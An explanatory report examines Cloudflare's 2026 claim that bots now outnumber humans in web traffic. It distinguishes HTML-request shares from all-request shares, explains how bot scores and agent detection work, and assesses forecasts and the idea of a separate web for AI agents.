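# Bots overtaking humans in web traffic, and the idea of separate webs for people and AI agents (2026)

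## What was reported in August 2026?

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, chief executive of the American internet company Cloudflare, announced that bots had overtaken people in web traffic, based on Cloudflare's count of traffic to its customers' sites. A bot is any software that makes web requests without a person directing each one. In the first week of August, Cloudflare presented a wallet and a browser for AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that visit sites or take actions there to carry out a task someone gave them. Executives and journalists used the traffic figure to explain why agents should have these tools. Some writers went further and suggested that if most visitors are machines, they might need a separate web.

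The claim that bots outnumber humans in web traffic can be tested by counting, though "outnumber" is slightly misleading. Cloudflare counts requests, not visitors, and one busy bot can make more requests in an hour than a person makes in a year. The claim that the web is dividing into one for people and one for agents needs different evidence, because it concerns what site owners build and whom they let in. Traffic percentages can't settle it, since every site could send bots and people the same pages even if bots made nine in ten requests, and a site with hardly any bot visitors could still keep a separate interface for them.

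### What happens when someone opens a page

When a person choosing between three hotels clicks on the first hotel's link, their browser sends a request, which is a message asking a web server for one item. This first request is for a document in HTML, the language people use to write web pages. The document holds the page's text and references to everything else the page needs, such as photographs, the file that sets the layout, scripts and tonight's room prices. The browser then sends a separate request for each of these. If each hotel's page needs fifty of them, one click causes 51 requests, and only one of those, the HTML request, fetches the page itself. Opening all three hotels' pages causes 153 requests, three of which are HTML requests.

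If the person gives the same job to an AI agent, the agent may need only the text, so it might fetch three HTML documents and skip the photographs. The agent would then make three requests in total compared with the person's 153, but both would make the same number of requests for HTML. These numbers are invented, but the choice of what to count is real. Cloudflare's headline figure covers only requests for HTML, as VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* made clear in June.

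An agent also has little reason to stop at three hotels. Prince often compares a person shopping for a camera, who might check five retailers, with an agent that could examine 5,000 sites for the same purchase. TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) repeats the example. An agent that looked at 300 hotels to recommend one to a single person would add 300 HTML requests to bot traffic.

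AI agents are much newer than crawlers, the bots that fetch pages in bulk to build a search index, train an AI model or copy content. A search engine's crawler had probably visited all three hotels' sites before the person began looking, which is how they came up in the results. Other bots check that the hotel's site is still running, or try stolen passwords on its login page. Of these bots, only the one comparing rooms for somebody is an AI agent. Some of the June coverage missed this distinction. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed the bots' entire share of traffic to "agentic bots", though it also noted that ordinary bots had passed humans more than a decade earlier.

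Cloudflare can count all this because requests from both people and bots pass through its servers, and it judges which is which. It runs a content delivery network, a set of servers in many places that keep copies of customers' pages and answer each visitor from somewhere nearby. If the first hotel is a customer, the guest's browser connects to Cloudflare, which can reply from its copy, pass the request on to the hotel's own server, or refuse it. The July article *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* describes the company as the content delivery network for nearly 20 percent of the internet, presumably meaning websites. Prince has since said more than 20%, and has put the network's load at about half a billion requests a second, warning that nobody had audited that number. The sample is enormous, but it consists of Cloudflare's customers, who did not join at random.

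### From June to September

In August, Prince told investors how Cloudflare's predictions of when bots would overtake humans in web traffic had changed (Earnings Whispers, *Cloudflare, Inc. Q2 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He said that when someone asked him in November 2025, the company's data pointed to the second half of 2027. When he repeated the exercise in March 2026, he got the first half of 2027. In May, his team told him that it had already happened.

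On 3 June Prince posted on X that bots had overtaken humans, beginning "Welp, that happened faster than I predicted". Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) reproduces the post and gives the split as 57.5% bots to 42.5% humans, citing Cloudflare Radar, the company's public traffic dashboard. In his replies Prince added that the date of the crossover was unclear because the data were "a bit messy". In March, perhaps two months before the crossover, his forecast was still at least seven months too late. Either bot traffic jumped very suddenly that spring or the data are hard to interpret, and whether the 57.5% figure supports the claim at all depends on how Cloudflare calculates it.

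Within days, Prince told NBC News that "bots don't click on ads" and suggested that charging bots for content could become a new business model for the internet, in remarks that The Washington Times (2026) carried on 6 June. In July Cloudflare announced controls that block AI training bots and agents by default while letting search crawlers through, together with a tool for charging visitors. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reported that more than half of all internet traffic was non-human. Thales, a French technology group that publishes a yearly report on bots, dates the crossover earlier, to 2023, according to Fortune (2026), which added that no single provider can see activity across the whole web.

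Cloudflare then held Agents Week, five days of product announcements from 3 to 7 August. On 4 August, it announced Cloudflare Wallets, a way for agents to spend their owners' money within set limits, and cloudflare.pay, an identity service that lets a merchant confirm whom an agent is acting for. The headline of Roberts (2026), *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping*, presents both as already available. Cloudflare (2026) used the future tense for Wallets, describing what it "will provide".

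On Thursday 6 August, Cloudflare introduced Kitesurf, a browser for agents that gives up exact visual rendering to save memory and computing power. Cloudflare's *Introducing Kitesurf* says AI agents sped up its development. Kitesurf came out as a beta, and InfoQ (2026) notes that it cannot yet play video or hold long logged-in sessions.

On the second-quarter earnings call the same day, Prince told investors that, for the first time, more than half the traffic crossing Cloudflare's network was not human. His new forecast was that, if current trends continue, non-human traffic could reach a thousand times human traffic in five years, making people "a rounding error on the Internet". He added, as a big caveat, that he had "called it wrong at every point along the way". TechSpot credited the forecast to Thomas Seifert, the chief financial officer, but the Earnings Whispers transcript and AllMind's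 *Q2 2026 Cloudflare Inc Earnings Call* (2026) both attribute it to Prince.

At 57.5 to 42.5, bots make about 1.35 requests for each human one. To reach 1,000 in five years, with human traffic level, bot traffic would have to grow about 740-fold, nearly quadrupling every year. Prince was extrapolating a trend he had already misjudged twice, though both times he had underestimated how fast bot traffic would grow.

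On 13 August, Shilovsky's *Cloudflare: Non-human traffic may reshape publishing models* (2026) presented the growth of AI traffic as a threat to publishers that depend on human attention. Cloudflare returned to the subject on 30 September with *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), a post about tools that let site owners see who visits, decide who gets in and charge for access.

The percentage hardly moved over these four months. What it was a percentage of changed from one telling to the next:

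| Date (2026) | Source | Bot share | Share of what, as worded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Tom's Hardware | 57.5% | "HTTP requests" |
| 4 June | SiliconANGLE | 57.4% | "all web traffic" |
| 6 June | The Washington Times | just over 57% | "all Internet traffic" |
| July | Cloudflare | more than 50% | "traffic on the Internet" |
| 23 July | Fortune | 57.5% | "webpage requests" |
| 4 August | Cloudflare's strategy chief, in Roberts | around 57% | "web traffic" |
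| 6 August | Prince, in Earnings Whispers | more than 50% | traffic across Cloudflare's network |
| 13 August | Shilovsky | almost 60% | "web traffic" |
| 30 September | Cloudflare | more than half | "traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare" |

Fortune's phrase "webpage requests" is the closest to what Radar counts for the 57.5% figure. "All Internet traffic" is the furthest off because it would also include video streams, phone apps and much else that doesn't involve fetching a web page. Cloudflare's own wording was broadest in July, when it covered the whole internet. By the end of September, it covered only the sites the company serves.

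### The argument for a different kind of web

Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, made the fullest case for rebuilding in her interview with Roberts on 4 August. She drew two conclusions from the "around 57%" figure.

Cohen argued that HTML pages are designed for human readers and contain much that a bot doesn't need, so a site could give bots the same information in a shorter form. In the hotel example, the person wants photographs and an attractive layout, while the agent could work from a few lines stating the room types, prices and cancellation terms.

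The other is about price. Publishers and data companies sell subscriptions partly because people find it tiresome to pay for things one at a time. Software can easily make dozens or hundreds of separate payments, so a seller could break its information into pieces and charge agents pennies for each. Cohen expects developers and AI companies that buy data to go first, and ordinary shoppers to follow once someone has built agents that are easy to use. "The internet needs a different business model," she said, describing a future in which every interaction online is a chance for commerce.

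The design argument seems plausible. The pricing argument works for only some sites. A hotel wants guests, so it has little reason to charge agents to read its rates. A travel magazine that reviews hotels and depends on advertising does have a reason to charge, because an agent that reads the reviews sees no advertisements and may never send its user to the site. An agent on a single errand may well be able to read hotel rates for free but have to pay for the magazine's reviews.

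Neither argument depends on bots being in the majority, although the 57% figure makes the change sound urgent. A short version of the page for agents pays for itself once agents bring in enough bookings, which might happen when they are 5% of visitors or might still not have happened at 80%.

### Who speaks of two webs

"Two webs" is a paraphrase, and the closest wording slightly predates the August launches. On 31 July, Beyatte (2026) wrote about Pilot Protocol, a start-up project, in *The Web Was Built for Us. The Machines Want Their Own*. His summary goes directly from the claim that machines now generate most of the web's traffic to the claim that they waste computation translating pages laid out for people. In June, VPNCentral had more mildly described a single web with a split audience, writing that the open web "now serves two audiences at once" and that companies would have to handle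 "that split".

August's articles mostly made narrower points. Mboizi (2026), in *Cloudflare Launches Kitesurf, a Lightweight Browser Built for AI Agents*, argued that agents, like people, need browsers designed for them. InfoQ quoted Kitesurf's engineers as saying that existing browser engines were "built for humans, not agents". But Kitesurf opens existing websites, so it does not amount to a separate web. On payments, Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, stressed that paid access now extends beyond crawlers to any caller and any resource. The charging tool from July can also bill human visitors, which does not fit the idea of a machines-only web.

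Cloudflare itself mostly writes of one Internet. In *Everything we launched during Agents Week*, Jones, Samborski and Liao described the aim as an Internet where humans and agents "cooperate instead of collide". But Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet*, from 6 August, describes "the human web" and "the Agentic Internet" as though they were two places, and promises to do the same job for both. The phrase "second audience", from September, again implies a single Internet.

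A reader commenting under the Tom's Hardware article reported a growing number of calls for the opposite arrangement, in which humans would move to a second internet to get away from bots, spam and advertisers.

### What Cloudflare sells

Cloudflare sells site owners tools to block bots and is building tools to let bots in for a fee. On the August call, Prince announced a five-year, $31.8 million contract with a digital media company that had come to Cloudflare partly "to combat aggressive scraping", the unwanted copying of its pages by bots. He also said that more than 80% of the major AI companies are customers. When an analyst asked how Cloudflare would make money from traffic that is mostly non-human, he said it does not charge extra for blocking malicious bots. He was most interested in charging a fee of "fractions of a penny" on each agent request that gets through. Later he raised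 the idea of sharing the money from agent visits with sites that use Cloudflare for free.

Cloudflare has a stake in the claim, because a hotel owner who believes that most visitors are now machines has more reason to buy its services. That doesn't make the number wrong, and anyone can inspect the data the company publishes on Radar. But Cloudflare decides which requests count as bots, announces the total and sells products for dealing with them. Thales, whose earlier date for the crossover competes with Cloudflare's, is also in the security business.

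## How is a bot's request told apart from a person's?

A web request carries no reliable sign of whether a person made it. When the guest's browser and the guest's AI agent each request the first hotel's page, the server receives two short messages that may look almost identical. Cloudflare has to infer which one came from the agent. It combines several kinds of evidence into a score for each request, and Radar uses that score to classify the request as bot or human.

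### Names, addresses and fingerprints

A request normally includes a line called the user-agent string, which names the software that sent it. It might name a version of Chrome on Windows, or GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training material. The sender writes this line, and a bot can name Chrome in it, so the string is good evidence of a bot but weak evidence of a person.

Cloudflare can check bots that declare themselves, and its *Verified bots* lists the accepted proofs. An operator can sign the bot's requests cryptographically under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, or publish the network addresses the bot uses and keep its user-agent string stable. The operator can also rely on reverse DNS, a lookup that turns a network address back into a domain name. A request fails the check if it names a search engine's crawler but comes from an address the search engine doesn't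 use. A verified bot must also behave well, for instance by obeying a site's crawling instructions. These checks establish who runs a particular bot, but they don't identify the source of unverified requests, which may come from people or from bots that never applied for verification.

Software also leaves traces in the way it connects. Before a server sends a page, it and the browser agree on how to encrypt it, and the browser's opening message lists the methods it supports. The contents and order of that list depend on the software. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called JA4 that condenses the message into a short code, which a server can compare with codes it has seen before. Once a page loads, a script can also collect a browser fingerprint, a set of details such as screen size, fonts and plugins.

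These details are most useful when they contradict each other. In *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, Cloudflare's August announcement of a new detection model, Pope gives the example of a request that names one browser while its connection has the pattern of another.

### From a score to a label

Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a scale from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). One part of the system compares every request with a database of known malicious fingerprints and gives clear matches a 1. Most scores between 2 and 99 come from a machine-learning model, which estimates the probability that the visitor is human from the request's headers (the lines of information sent with it, including the user-agent string), browser signals and session features. A script also looks for headless browsers, which software runs without a visible window.

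Radar then uses the score to sort requests into two classes. Cloudflare's *Bot classes* labels scores from 1 to 29 "likely automated" and scores from 30 to 99 "likely human", so a request that scores 31 adds as much to the human total as one that scores 99. A score of 0 falls into neither class and means that Cloudflare did not evaluate the request, perhaps because another rule had already redirected it. Cloudflare does not publish how it converts the model's probability into a score, so a score of 30 need not mean a 30% chance that the visitor is human.

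All the kinds of evidence described so far can affect Radar's labels, but only through the score. Pope lists machine learning, behavioural checks, script-based fingerprinting, the database of known patterns and the recognition of verified bots among the score's inputs. Cloudflare's *Bot vs. Human*, the chart's page, defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic, so the bot share includes both good bots, such as a search engine's crawler, and bad ones, such as a program trying stolen passwords.

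The evidence behind a score varies between sites. Customers on different plans get different checks, and some checks are optional. According to Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines*, customers who leave automatic updates off keep a fixed version of the machine-learning model. The same request could therefore get different scores on two hotels' sites.

The model changes over time too. Cloudflare used to release new versions months or years apart, but the version Pope announced in August retrains continuously on live traffic. Cloudflare tests each new version alongside the old one before letting it affect visitors, and warns customers that scores can shift as the model learns. A rise in Radar's bot share, such as the jump in late September 2026, may therefore reflect more bots or better detection. The 57.5% figure from June came from the older system.

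### Following a whole visit

Some bots look like ordinary visitors in a single request but not over ten minutes of activity. On 13 July, Cloudflare began rolling out a check that covers the whole session, or everything a visitor does on a site during one visit, according to its *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026).

According to Elmore and Wolters in *Introducing Precursor*, when a site owner turns Precursor on, Cloudflare adds a script to the site's pages as they pass through its network. The script records how the pointer moves, when the visitor presses keys (but not which keys), and whether the page is in view, and sends these records back at regular intervals. Cloudflare's servers check the records against one another. For example, typing should happen only while a text box is active. The results build up over the session, and Cloudflare uses them to adjust the session's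 bot score.

Site owners choose how strictly to check visitors. The default mode described in Cloudflare's *Precursor* works in the background but cannot guarantee that it has verified every session. The stricter mode may require visitors to complete a brief check before they can continue.

In August, Lee and Elmore reported in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that Precursor made 206 million evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 zones, an average of about 2,800 per zone. A zone is roughly a website domain that a customer has set up with Cloudflare. The evaluations are not a count of visitors or requests, and one long visit can produce many of them.

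Precursor probably had little effect on Radar's overall percentage that month. Cloudflare says it analyses more than a trillion requests a day. Even if each Precursor evaluation had changed the score of ten requests, that would have been about 0.2% of the total. Precursor's script also has to run in the visitor's browser, so it can't evaluate the simplest bots, which download a page's HTML without running any scripts.

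Lee and Elmore also found that suspicious behaviour often starts partway through a session, where a single check at the start would miss it. They also found that behaviour often shifts from human to agentic and back within one session, which is harder to fit into Radar's two classes. They give no percentage, so "often" could mean a third of sessions or a tiny fraction.

### When a person and an agent share a session

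Suppose the guest opens the three hotels' pages herself, then asks an assistant in her browser to book the second one. The assistant loads five pages to enter the dates and payment details, and she opens and checks the confirmation page. The session contains nine HTML requests, four of them hers and five the assistant's. If the assistant's requests count as bot traffic, the bot share of her session is 56%, even though she is the only visitor.

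Cloudflare's labels might not reproduce the split between a guest's requests and an assistant's when both share a session. Cloudflare uses a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, to measure one user's pattern of requests and smooth the bot score across them. This reduces the risk of treating a real person as a bot because of one odd request. In a shared session, however, smoothing could give every request the same label, making the measured bot share 0% or 100%.

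The result may also depend on where the agent's browser runs. Cloudflare's remote browser service signs its requests and always receives a bot score of 1, according to Lee's *The age of agents* (August 2025). If the guest's agent used that service, all five of its requests would count as automated, even though she had asked for the booking. If it worked inside her own browser, some or all of the same five might count as human. A site may have no way to tell the agent's requests from hers. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a post by the company, says that an assistant buying concert tickets for someone can look the same to the site as a person buying them directly.

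"Likely human" therefore means that a request resembles those made by people using browsers. The label doesn't establish that anyone looked at the page, and a person may still have wanted a page whose request was labeled "likely automated". The hotel gets its booking either way, but the travel magazine needs to know whether a person saw the page because it has advertisers to satisfy.

### What the 7% to 15% block rate measures

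Mistakes in the labels would matter less if Cloudflare published how often it makes them on real traffic. Fortune's July article on bot traffic, Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026), gives an error rate for detection systems, but the University of Bamberg study it cites measured something else. The article said the study had found "soft block rates of 7%-15%" from systems "misfiring on real traffic".

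In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) studied how often websites turn away the automated browsers that researchers use to study the web. Their software visited the homepages of the 10,000 highest-ranked sites on Tranco, a list of popular websites, using Chromium (the open-source browser on which Chrome is based) and Firefox, each with and without a visible window. The 40,000 visits ran from a data centre in Nuremberg between 27 February and 2 March 2026, and they made no attempt to disguise the browsers.

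A "soft block" was a reply with an error code meaning that access is forbidden, the visitor has sent too many requests, or the service is unavailable. Headless Chromium received one from 15.2% of the sites, while the other three set-ups each received one from 6.8% to 7.2% of them.

Every visitor in the experiment was a bot, so any detection system that blocked one had correctly recognised automation. The researchers sent no human visitors, so their figures can't show how often sites block people by mistake. They attributed the blocking to bot detection at 82% of the blocked sites. The rest refused every set-up they responded to, perhaps because of geographic restrictions or faulty servers.

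The 10,000 sites used as the denominator include more than 2,000 in each set-up that failed to connect. Among the sites that returned any reply, about a fifth blocked headless Chromium and just under a tenth blocked the others.

The rate also doesn't show how many bots the sites recognised, because a site can detect a bot and still let it in. Among the sites that loaded successfully, 46% ran scripts looking for at least one feature found only in automated browsers. Most blocking relied on much simpler evidence. Headless Chromium identified itself as headless Chromium, and Gundelach and colleagues traced 75% of the blocks that affected only that browser to this self-identification.

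Sites served by Cloudflare were the most likely to block. Of the 2,128 in the sample, 37% blocked at least one of the four browsers, compared with 26% of those served by Akamai, a rival network. Cloudflare's customers therefore turn away many obvious bots, but these figures don't measure how accurately Cloudflare labels the less obvious ones, which are the most likely to be counted as human in Radar.

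### How well detectors recognise agents

AI agents are harder to identify because many use ordinary browsers. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that agents can reach a website by nearly all the same routes as people and older bots, so the traces they leave overlap with both. It adds that companies that see a lot of web traffic may have an advantage in telling the three apart, which would favour Cloudflare.

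For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where seven AI agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. They then trained a program to sort each visit into one of eight groups, one for each agent and one for people. On a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, where 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.82 using browser fingerprints alone, largely because three of the agents shared fingerprints. It scored 0.999 using typing, scrolling and pointer movements.

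The program achieved that near-perfect result on tasks it had seen in training. When the researchers tested it on a task it had not seen, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone. Adding browser fingerprints brought the score back above 0.93. A real website has far more kinds of page than the test site, and its visitors are more varied than the undergraduates in the study.

The same researchers turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots and tested the seven agents against them. Six finished their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is on its list of verified bots, so it probably recognised Manus because the agent identified itself. The test doesn't show how Radar would have labelled the other six, since Cloudflare can give a request a low score and still let it through.

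Fayolle and colleagues in France tried 12 tools, including six AI agents, on websites with different defences. Some agents got past every defence tested, but the researchers could still distinguish all six from people by combining evidence from the network connection, the request and the browser. To represent people, they used their own machines, which can't cover the range of devices the public uses. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) uses a similar combination to work out which agent is visiting.

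The categories a detector uses can cause errors. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested three programs that had to classify every visitor as human or bot. They labelled 30.0% to 39.1% of AI agents as human. Adding a third category, for agents, eliminated this gap in detection. Radar's chart also has only two categories, but Cloudflare's model is different and uses far more data, so these percentages aren't an estimate of its error rate.

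They also can't be used as the error rate for bots in general. Many crawlers identify themselves, and a detector that misses a third of AI agents might still recognise nearly all of these crawlers. But Gundelach and colleagues cite an earlier test by Venugopalan and colleagues in which traffic bought from 20 bot services evaded detection about half the time. The overall miss rate depends on the mix of bots, which nobody outside Cloudflare can observe across its network.

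### How errors move the headline

A detector can mistake people for bots and bots for people, and the two errors partly cancel out in the bot total. Suppose 500 of 1,000 requests come from people and 500 from bots. If the detector labels 10% of the human requests as bots and 20% of the bot requests as human, it adds 50 to the bot total and removes 100. It then reports a bot share of 45% instead of the true 50%. If the two error rates were swapped, it would report 55%.

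In general, the measured bot share equals the true share multiplied by the fraction of bots the detector catches, plus the human share multiplied by the fraction of people it mislabels. The calculation also works backwards, from a measured share to the true one. The error rates below are invented, since Cloudflare's are unknown:

| Human requests labelled bot | Bot requests labelled human | Measured share if bots truly make 50% | True share if the measured figure is 57.5% |
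|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 45% | 67.9% |
| 15% | 15% | 50% | 60.7% |
| 20% | 10% | 55% | 53.6% |
| 20% | 5% | 57.5% | 50% |

If 500 of 1,000 requests come from bots and the detector mislabels 15% of each group, the measured bot share is still correct at 50%, even though 150 requests have the wrong label. A plausible total therefore doesn't prove that the individual labels are accurate.

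The last row shows how large labelling errors would have to be to create the crossover on their own. If the true bot share were 50% or less, Cloudflare would measure 57.5% only if the rate at which it mistakes people for bots exceeded the rate at which it misses bots by at least 15 percentage points. Cloudflare has a commercial reason to avoid mistaking people for bots. Pope writes that customers can tolerate an occasional bot getting through, but that wrongly turning away a real visitor is worse. A system tuned that way will tend to label doubtful requests as human, so Radar will count some bots as people. Undetected AI agents also lower the measured share. If Cloudflare's labels are skewed, they more likely understate the bot share of HTML requests than overstate it.

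## Do bots now make more web requests than people?

On Cloudflare's network, bots request more web pages than people do, but they make only about a third of all requests. In Radar's data, bots made 57.5% of HTML requests in early June 2026 and 34.8% of all requests, including those for images, scripts and data, over the whole of June. Prince used the HTML figure to announce that bots had passed human traffic "online", which sounds as if it covers all traffic.

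### Two percentages on one dashboard

TechnologyChecker, a company that crawls business websites, published monthly figures for all requests in *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), using data from Cloudflare Radar. Bots made 29.6% of all requests in January, 34.8% in June and 35.4% in August. Their share for the third quarter was 35.5%, up from 30.1% a year earlier. Bots are gaining on people by this measure too, but people still make about 1.8 requests for every bot request.

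The rise has not been steady. TechnologyChecker said in August that the share had gone up every month, but withdrew the statement in October because its own table showed falls in March and July. The July fall was tiny, from 34.79% to 34.75%.

Readers can see the gap between the two measures by changing a setting on Radar. The flyingpenguin blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* points out that the page Prince cited shows a bot majority, but selecting "All" there shows that about two-thirds of traffic is human.

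Part of the confusion comes from the similar abbreviations HTTP and HTML. HTTP is the set of rules that browsers and servers follow for every web request, whether or not the request is for HTML. The caption on Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* reads "Percentage of bot vs. human HTTP requests", which would fit either measure. IBM's *The web’s top user?*, an article based on a podcast panel, accordingly reported that bots made 57.6% of "HTTP requests" without mentioning HTML, much as Tom's Hardware had. Digital Applied (2026) more carefully described the 57.5% as a share of HTML traffic.

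### How both percentages can be true

People's browsers make about 2.5 times as many requests of all kinds per HTML page request as bots do. In June, bots made 57.5% of HTML requests and 34.8% of all requests, while people made 42.5% and 65.2%. Dividing each group's share of all requests by its share of HTML requests gives about 1.53 for people and 0.61 for bots, a ratio of about 2.5.

The percentages give the same answer. Bots made 1.35 HTML requests for each human one (57.5 divided by 42.5), but only 0.53 requests of all kinds for each human one (34.8 divided by 65.2). Dividing 1.35 by 0.53 gives 2.5. The comparison isn't exact, because the HTML share is from the start of the month and the share of all requests is a monthly average. Replacing the 34.8% average with the 35.2% that TechnologyChecker recorded for the week ending 22 June barely changes the result.

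In the hotel example, the guest's browser made 51 requests per page and her agent made one. The real gap is far smaller, for several likely reasons. Browsers keep copies of logos and scripts from earlier visits, so a returning guest requests fewer items. Some bots run a full browser and load every photograph. Many requests don't involve a web page, such as those a phone app makes to get the weather or a shop's software makes to check its stock. Cloudflare Radar's *2025 Year in Review* says that more than half of the dynamic traffic on Cloudflare's network involves APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, and that much of this API traffic is automated. Such requests add to the total for all traffic but not to the HTML count. The 2.5 is an average over all of this, so it doesn't measure how many pictures a page contains.

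A chart that starts at 30% early in 2026 and ends at 57% in June therefore joins two different measures, which makes bot traffic appear to nearly double within months. The bot share of all requests rose modestly, from 30.5% in the first quarter to 33.2% in the second. The 57% comes from the other measure, which had started well above 30%.

*The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026), published in March, reports that bots accounted for 30.5% of all traffic and more than 50% of HTML page requests in the first quarter. The 30.5% agrees with TechnologyChecker's figure. The HTML figure is harder to trust because the page is labeled a Cloudflare Radar special report but is on a public hosting service instead of Cloudflare's own site. If the HTML figure is right, bots were ahead in HTML requests before the May crossover that Prince described to investors.

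### Was it the first time?

The claim in Prince's post that bots had passed people "for the first time in the Internet's history" is very hard to defend, given Cloudflare's own figures from six months earlier.

On 15 December 2025, Cloudflare (2025) published its yearly review of traffic, which covered HTML requests from 1 January to 2 December. It divided these into requests from people, AI bots and "non-AI" bots. It counted Google's crawler, Googlebot, separately because it collects pages both for Google's search index and for training AI. At the start of 2025, non-AI bots made half of all HTML requests, seven percentage points more than people did. People therefore made about 43% of requests, and bots of all kinds made about 57%. When Prince announced 17 months after that that bots had overtaken people for the first time, he gave almost exactly the same share for bots.

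In 2025, people made an average of 43.5% of HTML requests, non-AI bots 47.9%, Googlebot 4.5% and other AI bots 4.2%, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*. Bots therefore made about 56.5% in total, only one point below the figure that made headlines in June 2026.

The shares also changed a lot during the year. In the first days of June 2025, non-AI bots' share of HTML requests was 25 points higher than people's. Cloudflare gives no exact figures for Googlebot and AI bots on those days, but if together they made 5% to 15% of requests, people made only 30% to 35%. All bots combined would then have made about two-thirds, a larger majority than in June 2026. The gap between non-AI bots and people began to narrow in mid-June 2025.

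From 11 September, people sometimes made more requests than non-AI bots, a category that excludes Googlebot. On 2 December, people made 47% of HTML requests and non-AI bots made 44%, but Googlebot and AI bots made the remaining 9%, bringing the bot total to 53%.

Prince's claim is therefore wrong on either reading of "traffic". As of June 2026, bots had not passed people in total requests, but they had passed them in HTML requests by January 2025 at the latest.

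One possible defence of Cloudflare is that the yearly review and Radar's chart may label requests differently, so a group counted as human in one might count as a bot in the other. Cloudflare did warn that the review's shares would differ from Radar's, but it gave the reason that Radar covered all types of content and did not mention different labels. People's share of HTML requests had been climbing for months, so they could also have gained a majority during the winter and lost it again in May. The crossover Prince saw would then have been real, but it would have been a return to the position of early 2025.

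The review also makes his forecasts puzzling. In November 2025, Cloudflare's data pointed to a crossover in the second half of 2027, but by the review's count, bots were probably already making more than half of HTML requests. His team must have based the forecast on different data or labels. Some of the surprise in May may therefore have come from a change in what they were measuring rather than from a sudden rush of bots.

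### What Prince told investors

The claim became broader in August, when Prince told investors that most traffic on Cloudflare's network in the second quarter was not human. StatementDog's *Cloudflare, Inc. (NET) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the call, shows that his prepared remarks did not mention HTML.

Bots made 33.2% of all requests on Cloudflare's network in that quarter, according to TechnologyChecker. The statement is correct only if "traffic" means requests for web pages. It would probably also be wrong if "traffic" meant the amount of data, because photographs and video take up far more data than text and people load most of them.

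The Stack's *Bots outnumber humans on Cloudflare's internet traffic for the first time*, an article about the call, specified that bots made 60.5% of requests "to HTML content". That is three points higher than in early June, while the bot share of all requests rose by only about half a point between June and August. The additional bot traffic may have been mostly programs fetching pages. A single day's reading can also differ from the monthly average, so the difference may mean little.

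The table below compares the two measures. The HTML figures for 2025 come from Cloudflare's yearly review, and the figures for all requests come from TechnologyChecker.

| Period | Bot share of HTML requests | Bot share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 57% | – |
| January to early December 2025 | about 56.5% on average | about 30% in the second and third quarters |
| 2 December 2025 | 53% | – |
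| First quarter of 2026 | more than 50%, according to Weiss | 30.5% |
| June 2026 | 57.5%, early in the month | 34.8% |
| August 2026 | 60.5%, according to The Stack | 35.4% |

In its founders' letter of 27 September, Cloudflare (2026) went back to making the claim without a number, describing a moment at which automated traffic "surpasses human activity".

Prince's forecast that non-human traffic could reach a thousand times human traffic in five years would require much faster growth than the figures for all requests show. In the third quarter of 2025, bots made 0.43 requests for each human one. A year later they made 0.55, an increase of 28%. If that ratio kept growing by 28% a year, bots would pass people in early 2029, and the ratio would reach a thousand to one in about 31 years.

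Growth was faster during 2026. If the pace from the first quarter to the third continued, bots would pass people in all requests around the end of 2027 and reach a thousand to one in about 17 years. TechnologyChecker itself expects bots to pass 40% of requests sometime in 2027. These projections are as crude as Prince's, and a burst of new agents could make bot traffic grow faster than they predict. But bots' share of all requests has so far shown nothing like the near-quadrupling every year that his forecast needs.

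### The jump on 24 September

Projections from Radar also depend on Cloudflare labelling requests consistently from month to month, and a sign appeared in late September that it may not have done so.

From 1 to 23 September, bots made an average of 35.2% of all requests. On 24 September their share rose from 37.6% to 39.6%, and it stayed close to that level until the end of the month. TechnologyChecker found a rise on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The mix of devices the bots appeared to use did not change, and Cloudflare had posted no note on Radar about any event that day.

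TechnologyChecker concluded that Cloudflare had probably changed which requests it classified as automated. New bots would be unlikely to appear in three distant countries on the same day, in the same proportions as the old ones, and all stay. Cloudflare continuously retrains its detection model, which could have caused the jump, though nobody has shown that it did. A large operator could instead have switched on bots in many countries at once.

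A change of labels would make the two periods hard to compare, but it would not mean that the new percentage is wrong. Cloudflare may have started to catch bots that it used to count as people, in which case the earlier figures were too low. Over the past year, the bot share of all requests took four or five months to rise by about two percentage points. TechnologyChecker's provisional figure for September is 36.2%, the highest of the year, but without the last week the month would have shown a slight fall from August.

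A step of that size could not by itself account for the 57.5% in June, which was 7.5 points above half, but it could easily shift the date of a crossover. When bots and people each make close to half of HTML requests, a small change in labelling can put either ahead overnight, so the exact month of the crossover means little.

### The same count in different countries

In some countries, bots make more requests than people even when all types of request are counted. According to TechnologyChecker, bots' share of requests in mid-June ranged from 11.8% in Mexico to 76.6% in Singapore, and was 49.4% in the United States. In the first three weeks of September, before the jump, bots made 51.8% of all requests from the United States and just over 50% of those from Germany.

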